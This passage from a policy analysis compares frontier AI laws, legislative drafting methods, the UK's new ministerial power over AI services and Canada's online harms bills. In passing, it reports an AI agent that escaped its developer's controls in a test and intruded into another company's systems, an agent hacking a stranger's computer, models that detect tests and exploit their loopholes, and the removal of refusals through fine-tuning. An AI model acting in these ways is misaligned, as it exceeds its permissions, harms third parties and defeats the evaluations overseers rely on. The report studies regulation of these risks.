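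Adding attacks on encryption to the Online Safety Act's list of harms would therefore change nothing in this case. It would also help little if someone later posted the method on a forum. Even if the forum deleted the post within an hour, everyone who had read it would still know how to carry out the attack.

The measures that protected the public were mostly voluntary. The companies told the US government promptly, consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They mentioned no law requiring these steps. General security law adds little protection. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their own products that attackers are actively exploiting, but these flaws are in mathematics that everybody uses, and the companies reported no attacks.

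In July, Anthropic had chosen to publish two other attacks, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Publishing was reasonable because neither attack affected any system in use, and holding back in December was reasonable too. But a less careful developer could have published everything or told nobody. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

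### How frontier AI laws choose their subject

Frontier AI laws regulate models and their developers, whether or not there is a service with users. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

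Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) it was trained on, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under half of California's. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is becoming a worse guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to answer each question. California's threshold counts the computing used for later fine-tuning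 but not for answering questions.

SB 53 also defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion. On a literal reading, this leaves out a gang that uses a model's findings to plan and run its own attack on the banks, because people would be in charge throughout.

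California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, including risks from internal use, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not let it block a model. Large developers must also publish a report on each new model when they release it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Employees who work on these risks have legal protection if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them a way to do so anonymously.

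*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies ways to check them. One purpose is to gather evidence for later laws. California's Act has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

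The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its lower threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must always assess the risks of manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

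| Law | Models covered | Developers with the main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | General-purpose, above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | General-purpose, above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
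| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Any provider that places such a model on the EU market | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |

### Would any of these laws have required a report?

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" probably doesn't include the cryptography findings. It covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in December, and there is no sign that the models deceived anyone. The findings might appear in the quarterly summaries of internal risk, but only if the company chose to include them.

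The Hugging Face breach comes closer to meeting the legal threshold. The agent got round OpenAI's controls in a test that was not designed to make it do so. OpenAI could still argue that breaking out is different from deceiving, and that a modest intrusion into one company's systems is far from a billion-dollar disaster.

Model theft is another gap. If spies copied a frontier model's weights (the parameters that are in effect the model itself), California would require an incident report only if the theft led to death or injury. The EU's code is much stricter and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including model theft.

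But the EU rules might not apply to a model that stays inside the company. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under the Act's preamble, models used for purely internal processes are also exempt in some circumstances, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Companies that follow the code assess risks throughout a model's life, but they send the Commission the full report on those risks only around the time the model goes on the market. A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers would have a reasonable argument that it had no obligations to the Commission yet.

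### What the US government could block

The federal government already influences which models the public can use, although Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary federal review of models before release. In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress. Five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). These critics are political opponents of the administration, but a company would also struggle to prepare for a test without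 knowing its standards.

Companies also set their own limits. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful abilities in that area at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would write federal oversight of AI into law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

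| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could block | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Pending in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Release of any advanced model that lacks federal approval | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
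| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous; it could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill whose duties varied with the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The top tier covered roughly five companies. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill, is not formally on the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

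Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly cover internal use, because government evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it, even if only its own staff would use it. Under MONITOR, a company needs approval to release a model, so a developer that never released one might never have to apply. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the stranger whose computer the agent breaks into in the fourth test case.

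Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

The power to block a model would have been of limited use in the cryptography case, because keeping both models off the market would not repair the algorithms, and another laboratory might find the same weaknesses. The people who run vulnerable systems need early warning. The SAFE outline includes incident reporting, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Whether that helps will depend on if the final text counts a discovery as an incident or, like California's, requires harm first.

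### Where the two kinds of law meet

From January 2027, two EU laws could apply if ChatGPT gives a user working instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen. The Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT as a service, at least when it searches the web, and requires OpenAI to reduce risks to public health. The AI Act covers the underlying model, whether or not it searches the web, and requires OpenAI to reduce the risk that the model helps people make weapons.

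Content rules and California's SB 53 also measure danger differently. A content rule usually treats the thousandth copy of a bomb manual like the first. SB 53 does not count information from a model as a catastrophic risk if the public can get something substantially similar from a source other than an AI model. The law is therefore concerned with the extra help a model gives. This is a better measure of catastrophic risk, but it is harder to establish because someone has to work out what the user could have found without the model.

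In Britain the same private conversation could fall outside both kinds of law, although the user might be committing a terrorism offence. The Online Safety Act's main duties don't cover private replies that an AI writes without running a search. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, explain that British governments chose to regulate the use of AI rather than its development. The government elected in 2024 promised to address the most powerful models but had not done so when the paper was written.

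Smaller models can fall outside all of these laws. A program that designs proteins for drug research might help someone design a toxin, but it is not a general-purpose model and may have needed only a tiny fraction of the computing power set by the thresholds. Ritchie and colleagues propose separate defensive measures against such biological design tools. They also want a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI, which suggests they don't expect one law to cover both.

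Frontier AI laws cover downloadable models when their developer releases them. The laws then lose most of their effect, because users can weaken or remove a model's refusals with fairly light fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes far less. Digital-safety law does not cover someone running a model alone at home either, since that person is not offering a service.

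### Are catastrophic-risk rules premature?

People have long argued that lawmakers should deal with present harms first. In 2018, according to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines. In 2022, the British government told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. Both positions were reasonable at the time because there was nothing to investigate.

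Doubts about the need for rules on dangerous capabilities are now much harder to defend for cyberattacks. Ziosi and her co-authors point out that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The evidence on biological weapons is more limited because it still comes largely from tests of knowledge, so someone could consistently accept the case for cybersecurity rules and still doubt the case for rules on biological weapons.

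Someone could also accept the danger but think the rules are badly aimed. They bind large companies, many of which already had safety policies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. The rules also depend heavily on testing, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore comply fully with the law and still report in good faith that a dangerous model is safe.

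Lawmakers also depend on the regulated companies for expertise. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the analysis wrong, but few people both understand these models and have no ties to their developers.

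Defenders can reply that publishing a framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, and that a promise the state can enforce is better than one the company can quietly drop. The objection that reporting duties are premature is especially weak, because those duties produce the evidence that sceptics say is missing. Powers to block a model need a stronger justification, because a mistaken order could keep a useful model from hospitals that would have used it to find their own security flaws. The dispute over the June export controls suggests that standards should be set before the power is used again.

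A reporting law produces evidence only about what it requires companies to report. Ziosi and her co-authors say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state could add a duty to report, confidentially and within days, any test showing that a model can defeat widely used security measures. But a government office holding a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies, so the duty might have to require only a warning that a weakness exists. The company would then keep the method to itself until someone is ready to fix the weakness.

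## Drafting laws for technology that keeps changing

Most of the gaps described so far arose because drafters wrote conditions to fit existing products, and later products did not meet them. Legislators can close such a gap with another act, but that often takes years, and AI products change within months. Drafters therefore try to write laws that will still work for products nobody has built yet. They have six main ways to do this, and most modern statutes combine several.

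| Drafting choice | Example | Argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the technology | Canada's planned class of chatbot services | Companies can tell whether the law covers them | A product of another kind falls outside |
| Technology-neutral wording | The US deepfake law's "any other computer-generated or technological means" | The rule still applies when the tools change | Its limits may stay unclear until a court decides |
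| General duty of care | Australia's duty to take "appropriate action" | Companies must deal with new risks without waiting for a new rule | A cautious regulator may ask for little |
| Numerical threshold | The EU's 45 million users for very large services | It is easy to check and spares small firms | The number may stop matching the danger |
| Delegated power | UK ministers' new power over AI services | It is quicker than a new act | Parliament has less control |
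| Review or expiry clause | The required review of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 | Legislators have to look at the law again | They can ignore a review, and a useful law can lapse |

Some of these choices make up for the weaknesses of others. For example, the EU's AI Act sets a threshold for computing power but lets the European Commission change it without new legislation. In Australia, the required review recommended the duty of care that Parliament passed in November 2026.

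Expiry clauses put more pressure on legislators than reviews do. The US Congress gave one of its main foreign-surveillance powers an expiry date in 2008, and had to vote on renewing it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date suits a power that people fear the state will abuse, but it would suit a deepfake law less well, because victims could lose their protection if legislators were too busy to renew it.

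### Naming the technology or describing the act

Technology-neutral drafting means writing a rule in terms of an act or effect, without naming the technology that produces it. Ronald Leenes, a professor of regulation at Tilburg University, describes how the Dutch Supreme Court applied an old property offence to electricity. The court reasoned that the offence existed to protect people's assets, and that electricity resembles other assets because it has value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it. The legislature did not have to create a new offence, whereas English law has a separate offence of dishonestly using electricity.

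A law that names a technology risks missing others that cause the same harm. Texas's 2019 election law covers only video, so it does not apply to an automated phone call in a candidate's cloned voice. But drafters can name a technology and still leave room for its successors. In 1988 Congress protected rental records for "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials", and courts have since applied that law to streaming.

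Neutral wording solves only some of the problems that new technology causes. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguishes four. A new technology may need rules of its own, as nudification tools did. It may be uncertain whether an old rule applies, as with the question of whether ChatGPT is a search engine. A rule may cover too much or too little, as British safety duties do when they leave out standalone chatbots. Or a rule may depend on an assumption that is no longer true, such as that a harasser will keep posting the same picture. Neutral wording mainly stops a rule from covering too little, often by making the rule's limits less certain.

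*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) describes drafting laws for changing technology as a trade-off between how long a law lasts and how clear its requirements are. The right balance depends on, among other things, how quickly the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. Koops suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules, placing them at different levels of legislation and evaluating them periodically.

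The most detailed criticism of technology neutrality comes from copyright. Since 1976, American copyright law has protected works in any medium "now known or later developed". In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg argues that this approach often defeats its own purpose, for four reasons. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarises them as prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretense.

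Legislators who write a technology-neutral law can't know what it will cost to apply it to something that doesn't exist yet. It's often unclear which cases a neutral law covers, and people may litigate over this for years because legislators assume that the law needs no updating. Judges also see the same product differently. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs. Neutral rules are also presented as treating everyone equally, when in practice they can favour established businesses over newcomers.

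The first two problems would also affect a neutral rule on chatbots. A law that prohibited any online service from fostering emotional dependence would cover companion chatbots, but it might also cover an online support group for recovering alcoholics.

Greenberg instead proposes a law that lists known technologies and uses neutral wording within each category. Courts and agencies would then decide whether and how the law applies to an innovation. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's criticism but doubts this remedy, because it replaces one unclear boundary with several and leaves people waiting for an agency's decision. The UK's Online Safety Act supports Linford's doubt, because it lists kinds of service and lawyers now argue about what each kind includes.

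Paul Ohm, an American law professor, made a different case for specific laws in a 2010 article on surveillance. He argued that when a specific law goes out of date, legislators have to reconsider how much power the police should have. Under a neutral law, that power can grow with the technology without a vote. But this works only if legislators respond. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) finds that forty years of technological change have exposed gaps and inconsistencies in America's 1986 law on electronic communications, and calls for neutral rules.

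Dickinson (2026) opposes all special laws for new technology, arguing that they protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace lasting legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". Dickinson prefers general common-law tools such as negligence and fraud. The Air Canada case, in which ordinary law made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake, fits that argument well. But the passenger knew whom to sue and could prove what he had lost. Someone whose anonymous harasser posts deepfakes of her may be unable to identify the harasser or prove her losses.

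### Do principles age better than rules?

Two people who shaped the Online Safety Act defended its approach before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026. Sir Jeremy Wright was the minister in charge when the government published its plans in 2019, and Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law at the University of Essex, helped develop the duty-of-care model. Wright said a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms "becomes out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it". Woods said making services examine what they are developing helps with future-proofing. Both acknowledged they were not impartial.

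The committee's chair asked about an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began. Wright suggested that harms might be multiplying as fast as companies dealt with them. That is possible but hard to test, because nobody knows what children would have seen without the Act. He also said that Ofcom was not prepared to do everything the Act allowed.

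Standalone chatbots are a harder test for Wright's claim. Parliament gave the Act flexible duties but applied them only to a closed list of services. When companion chatbots became popular, the duty to assess risks was broad enough to cover many of the new risks, but Ofcom could not apply it to the chatbots' makers because their services weren't on the list.

Kaminski (2023), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, argues that changes in how people use technology can alter the "imagined regulatory scene", the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel's term for the setting people have in mind when they discuss a policy. The drafters of the Online Safety Act pictured one person posting, other people reading and a company in between. In a private chatbot conversation, the company's product writes the words and only the user reads them. Requiring reasonable care still makes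 sense in that setting, but the definitions around that requirement don't fit it.

Woods also told the committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on things Parliament had specifically mentioned, such as takedown systems and age checks, and that she had perhaps been wrong about how far the regulator would go without explicit direction. Because a company that follows the codes counts as complying with the duty, a broad principle can shrink in practice to the few measures the codes contain.

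Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, believes the British Act requires platforms to look for illegal content before anyone complains, but he says Ofcom disagrees. Canada's bill expressly states that companies have no such duty. Whether or not Canada's policy is right, an explicit sentence in the British Act would have settled the question.

Principles can also be hard on small firms. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that a company understands a rule that requires a particular component, but may not know which technologies satisfy a rule that requires only a result. Some technology-neutral regulations address this by giving examples of technologies that comply.

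Wright's claim is therefore convincing about the precautions companies must take, since a list of precautions would have needed constant revision. It is less useful for deciding which companies the law covers, because a principle has no effect if the regulator has no power to apply it. Australia avoided that problem with a catch-all class of service, which also covers village newsletters.

### A law about the spread of content

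British ministers have called the omission of chatbots from the Online Safety Act a loophole. Rei-Anderson thinks this understates the problem, because the Act is fundamentally about making platforms limit the spread of illegal or harmful content. A chatbot can cause harm without anything spreading. A user may generate an illegal picture for himself, or a conversation may damage him even if no reply is illegal. If Rei-Anderson is right, adding chatbots to the list of services the Act covers might achieve little.

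Compliance would also be hard to define. Chatbots' replies are unpredictable, so methods for assessing the risks of social media posts may not work for them. As of February 2026, Ofcom had mostly pursued easy targets such as suicide forums and pornography sites with weak age checks, so it was unclear what counted as adequate compliance even for Facebook. Rei-Anderson hoped that the government would not rush, partly because other laws were available. The UK's data-protection regulator was reportedly already investigating X and xAI over the Grok deepfakes.

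There is still a good case for extending the Act. Ofcom already has investigators and can impose large fines, and creating a separate regime would take years. Data-protection law can help a woman whose photograph someone has uploaded to an image generator, but it offers much less to a user whose chatbot encourages her to kill herself.

The new duties also don't have to be about how content spreads. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers accepted that chatbots work differently from social media and search engines and need more tailored duties. Such a duty is easy to write for an image generator, because the company can find out whether the system produces child abuse images and add safeguards until it stops. Rei-Anderson's objection is much stronger for long conversations, where the harm may not be in any single reply.

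### How section 216A works

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The section, in force since April 2026, lets ministers use regulations to amend any provision of the Online Safety Act except one definition.

Parliament limited the power to two purposes. The regulations must aim to reduce the risk of harm to individuals in the UK either from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most important. A child abuse image falls under the first purpose because the image itself is illegal. The second purpose can apply even when the output may be lawful, as when a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank, because the letter helps him commit fraud, which is a priority offence.

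An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if little of its content is AI-generated. It does not need a sharing or search function, so the definition covers a companion chatbot that answers only from its model. It would also cover a shop whose website has an AI help bot.

Ministers can give these services the same or similar duties on illegal content as social networks and search engines have. They can add duties to tackle fraudulent advertisements and report child abuse material. The new duties may cover every kind of illegal AI-generated content, whereas some current duties cover only priority offences. Ministers can also give Ofcom powers to demand information, write codes of practice and impose fines.

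The regulations can treat different AI services differently, exempt some of them and set thresholds. An overseas service would be covered if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. It would also be covered if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

Ministers can also rewrite the provisions on bots, including the test of whose state of mind counts when a bot produces content. This would let them address cases where a chatbot encourages suicide although nobody at the company intended it. The only thing they cannot change is the definition of "harm", which the Online Safety Act limits to physical or psychological harm.

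Regulations under section 216A need the approval of both Houses of Parliament, which can accept or reject the ministers' published draft but cannot amend it. Lawyers call a power to change an act by regulation a Henry VIII power. Ministers had to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they had already published draft regulations. They do not have to make any regulations, and the power has no expiry date.

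### The December 2026 consultation

The government's consultation on using the power runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, and DCMS says ministers will put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is asking how to close the gap, not whether to. The government proposes a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom, which should make it easier to write suitable duties than if every chatbot were treated as a social network or search engine.

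The proposals go well beyond chatbots. DCMS lists image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators among the services now outside the Act, and mentions targeted exemptions.

Image generators fit the new power best. If the regulations covered the standalone Grok app, Ofcom could investigate illegal images that the app created.

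Agents are harder to regulate. If a fraudster uses an online agent to send thousands of scam messages, the company offering it could have a duty to anticipate and prevent such use. But people also run agents on their own computers, using a model they rent from a developer. Then only the developer is providing an internet service, and it may not see what the agent does. If the user has also downloaded the model, there may be no service to regulate.

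A company might have to stop its code generator from building fake bank login pages, because those facilitate fraud. But the power to deal with the misuse of AI services does not cover someone who asks the same tool for help breaking into a hospital's computers, because hacking offences are not on the priority list. Ministers could probably add them, since the Online Safety Act already lets them extend the offences it covers. Unless they do, companies that provide coding tools would have few duties to prevent hacking, the danger that most worries security experts.

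### What the power cannot reach

Regulations under section 216A could not cover an AI that persuades voters with true statements, because arguing for a lawful candidate is not a crime. This would still be so if the AI had been secretly instructed to favour that candidate, unless the instruction amounted to an offence such as foreign interference.

The power does not cover most private conversations with chatbots either. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions is neither producing illegal content nor helping anyone commit an offence. Before the power became law, Woods told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, that a rule had to concern illegal activity to fit into a crime bill, although the problems with chatbots also involve mental health and addiction. She called the result "a partial solution".

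Other measures may give children more protection, but they would do little for an adult in a mental-health crisis. Ministers sought a separate power over children's internet access in a schools bill, and The News International reports plans to ban sexual chatbot conversations with minors and require breaks for under-18s.

Section 216A is worded more broadly than older safety duties in one respect, because it refers to harm to individuals in the UK, whether or not they use the service. But when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer on its own initiative, nobody has intended an offence, and hacking is not a priority offence anyway. A developer with an unreleased model is even further outside the section's reach, because it offers no internet service to anyone in the UK. Ministers would need a new act to regulate that developer.

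### The argument over delegated powers

Woods estimated that the proposed powers would let ministers make changes amounting to "a third of the Online Safety Act". Critics told Yan that a yes-or-no vote was too little scrutiny for so much law, and that technology companies would find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of members of Parliament. Owen Bennett, formerly Ofcom's head of international online safety, worried about public trust. The Act is controversial, and he thinks its survival depends on governments being able to say that public opinion produced it.

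Weak scrutiny could also make the rules easier to challenge in court. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, but they can quash regulations that exceed the power they were made under. In 2023 ministers used a Henry VIII power to let the police restrict protests that caused "more than minor" disruption. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2025 that this was unlawful because the act concerned serious disruption. A chatbot company could bring a similar case if ministers stretched the definition of "illegal" content to include replies that are harmful but lawful.

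The government said it wanted the power so that it would not have to wait for another suitable bill. It said it could not put detailed duties in the Crime and Policing Bill because it did not yet have evidence about which measures would work. Hanson and Levitt added that regulations would allow full consultation on new risks. The government also argued that the power was predictable because of its two purposes and its similarity to existing duties. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, partly agreed, telling Yan that the changes "aren't necessarily a blank cheque" because they concern specific harms.

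These reasons justify leaving the detailed duties until later, but they are less convincing for letting ministers decide which services to regulate. In its memorandum, the government said ministers would act "if the evidence supports this course of action", but their consultation is written as if they had already decided to act. Parliament could have debated that decision properly.

Companies have to plan for rules they have not seen. The operator of a small companion app, for example, cannot yet tell whether it will be exempt. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects chatbots to need tailored rules that will add complexity to an Act he already considers too prescriptive.

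Canada also plans to leave most of the detail to regulations, but Bill C-34 would make more of the basic decisions first. The bill names chatbots, so members of Parliament can debate and amend that choice. Canadian regulations usually take effect without a vote in Parliament, so elected members may have less say over the details than in Britain. Still, a large chatbot company in Canada would know once the bill passed that it had to prepare. Britain could have given companies the same notice by naming standalone chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act and leaving only their duties to regulations.

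## How lawmakers' attention moves between technologies, and what it leaves behind

Lawmakers can give serious attention to only a few problems at a time, and political scientists call this short list the policy agenda. A problem's place on it depends only partly on how much harm the problem does. Lawmakers in many countries have taken up deepfakes, social media and chatbots, but they have been slower to take up dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. Laws on deepfakes and chatbots might make laws on dangerous models easier to pass, or they might use up the attention that those laws would need.

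### Four accounts of political attention

Anthony Downs, an American economist, described an "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay on environmental politics. At first only specialists care about a problem. Then something alarms the public, who want a quick solution. Interest falls as people realise what they would have to give up to solve it, and eventually another problem replaces it. Downs added that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlast it. On this account, the public will worry intensely about chatbots only briefly, but whatever lawmakers set up during that period will matter for much longer.

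In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished three largely independent "streams": the problems people notice, the solutions specialists have been developing (often before anyone asked for them), and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A new law becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a brief opportunity, which Kingdon called a policy window. If this is right, lawmakers will respond to a new AI harm with whichever proposal is ready, even if it was designed for something else.

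In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. They argued that a small group of officials, companies and experts often controls an issue and shares a view of it. For AI, that view might be that the technology is mainly a source of economic growth. If the shared view loses support, or the issue moves to a different ministry or committee, outsiders gain influence and policy can change abruptly. Their account predicts a long run of failed or minor AI bills, followed by a burst of legislation once politicians start to see AI as a danger.

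The psychologist Amy Orben focused more on research in "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics" (2020), which begins with a 1941 study in which more than half the children were judged severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In Orben's cycle, politicians respond to worry about a new technology by asking scientists for answers. The panic can be about a real harm, but the scientists start almost from scratch, and a newer technology becomes the main worry before they have good evidence. If this pattern holds, legislators will turn to chatbots before anyone has settled what social media does to children.

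### Canada's first two attempts

Canada is a good test because its governments have tried to pass much the same law three times, before and after chatbots became popular.

In July 2021, Canadian ministers published a plan covering hate speech, terrorist content, incitement to violence, child sexual exploitation and intimate images shared without consent, according to the Government of Canada's *Creating a Safe, Inclusive and Open Online Environment* (2021). The plan would have given platforms 24 hours to take down harmful content and allowed some platforms to be blocked. CTV News' *Clock ticking on promised but 'problematic' online harms bill* notes that the government presented the plan two weeks before calling an election.

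The consultation drew 422 unique responses and 8,796 individual submissions (Government of Canada, 2022). Most respondents supported federal rules of some kind, but many objected to the ones proposed (Government of Canada, *What We Heard*). The most damaging criticism concerned proposals to make platforms monitor users' posts and report some to the police. In 2022 the government formed an expert panel, partly to answer fears of a "surveillance state" (Patriquin, 2026, *Feds reconvene Trudeau-era online harms panel amid chatbot fears*).

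The second attempt was Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act of February 2024. It exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. It had no provisions on chatbots, although ChatGPT was already more than a year old. In June 2022 the government had introduced a separate AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. Both bills died on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament's session ended.

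### The Tumbler Ridge shooting and Bill C-34

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The date and the number of victims come from the police statement, the RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). BetaKit's *Ottawa introduces bill to ban social media for kids under 16* puts the shooting in January and says the teenager killed nine people, a figure that includes the shooter. Police first announced ten deaths and then corrected the total, according to CFTK-TV's *What we know about the victims of the mass shooting*.

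About ten days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the shooter's disturbing conversations with ChatGPT. Its automated systems had flagged them several times in June 2025, and employees had debated whether to tell the police. Managers decided that the conversations did not meet the company's threshold for contacting police and banned the account instead. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened legislation. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reports that OpenAI later said it would have reported the messages under its new procedures.

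On 24 February, two McGill University researchers sent ministers a proposal, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). They argued that the government should bring back the core of the old bill and add chatbots to the services it regulated. The government could keep the planned regulator, the duties to assess risks and the protections for children. With such a law, they wrote, the government would already have known OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, which it instead learned from a newspaper.

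Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, disagreed in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026). He pointed out that the old bill, C-63, dealt with harmful content spreading to large audiences, whereas a chatbot conversation has no audience and resembles a private message or a search. Detecting a dangerous user would mean analysing private conversations, which C-63's drafters had avoided after the backlash of 2021. Geist wanted a separate law that would make chatbot companies disclose their safety policies and let people see whether the companies followed them.

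Owen and Hayes also opposed making reports to the police the centre of the law, so the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. They disagreed mainly about whether a framework built for public posts could regulate private conversations without requiring surveillance.

The government reconvened the 2022 panel two days after receiving the McGill proposal. In April, the culture minister, Marc Miller, was still leaving it to the panel to advise on chatbots, and several members publicly urged him to include them in the online harms bill. Lianna McDonald, who runs the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, called excluding them "short-sighted", according to rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026).

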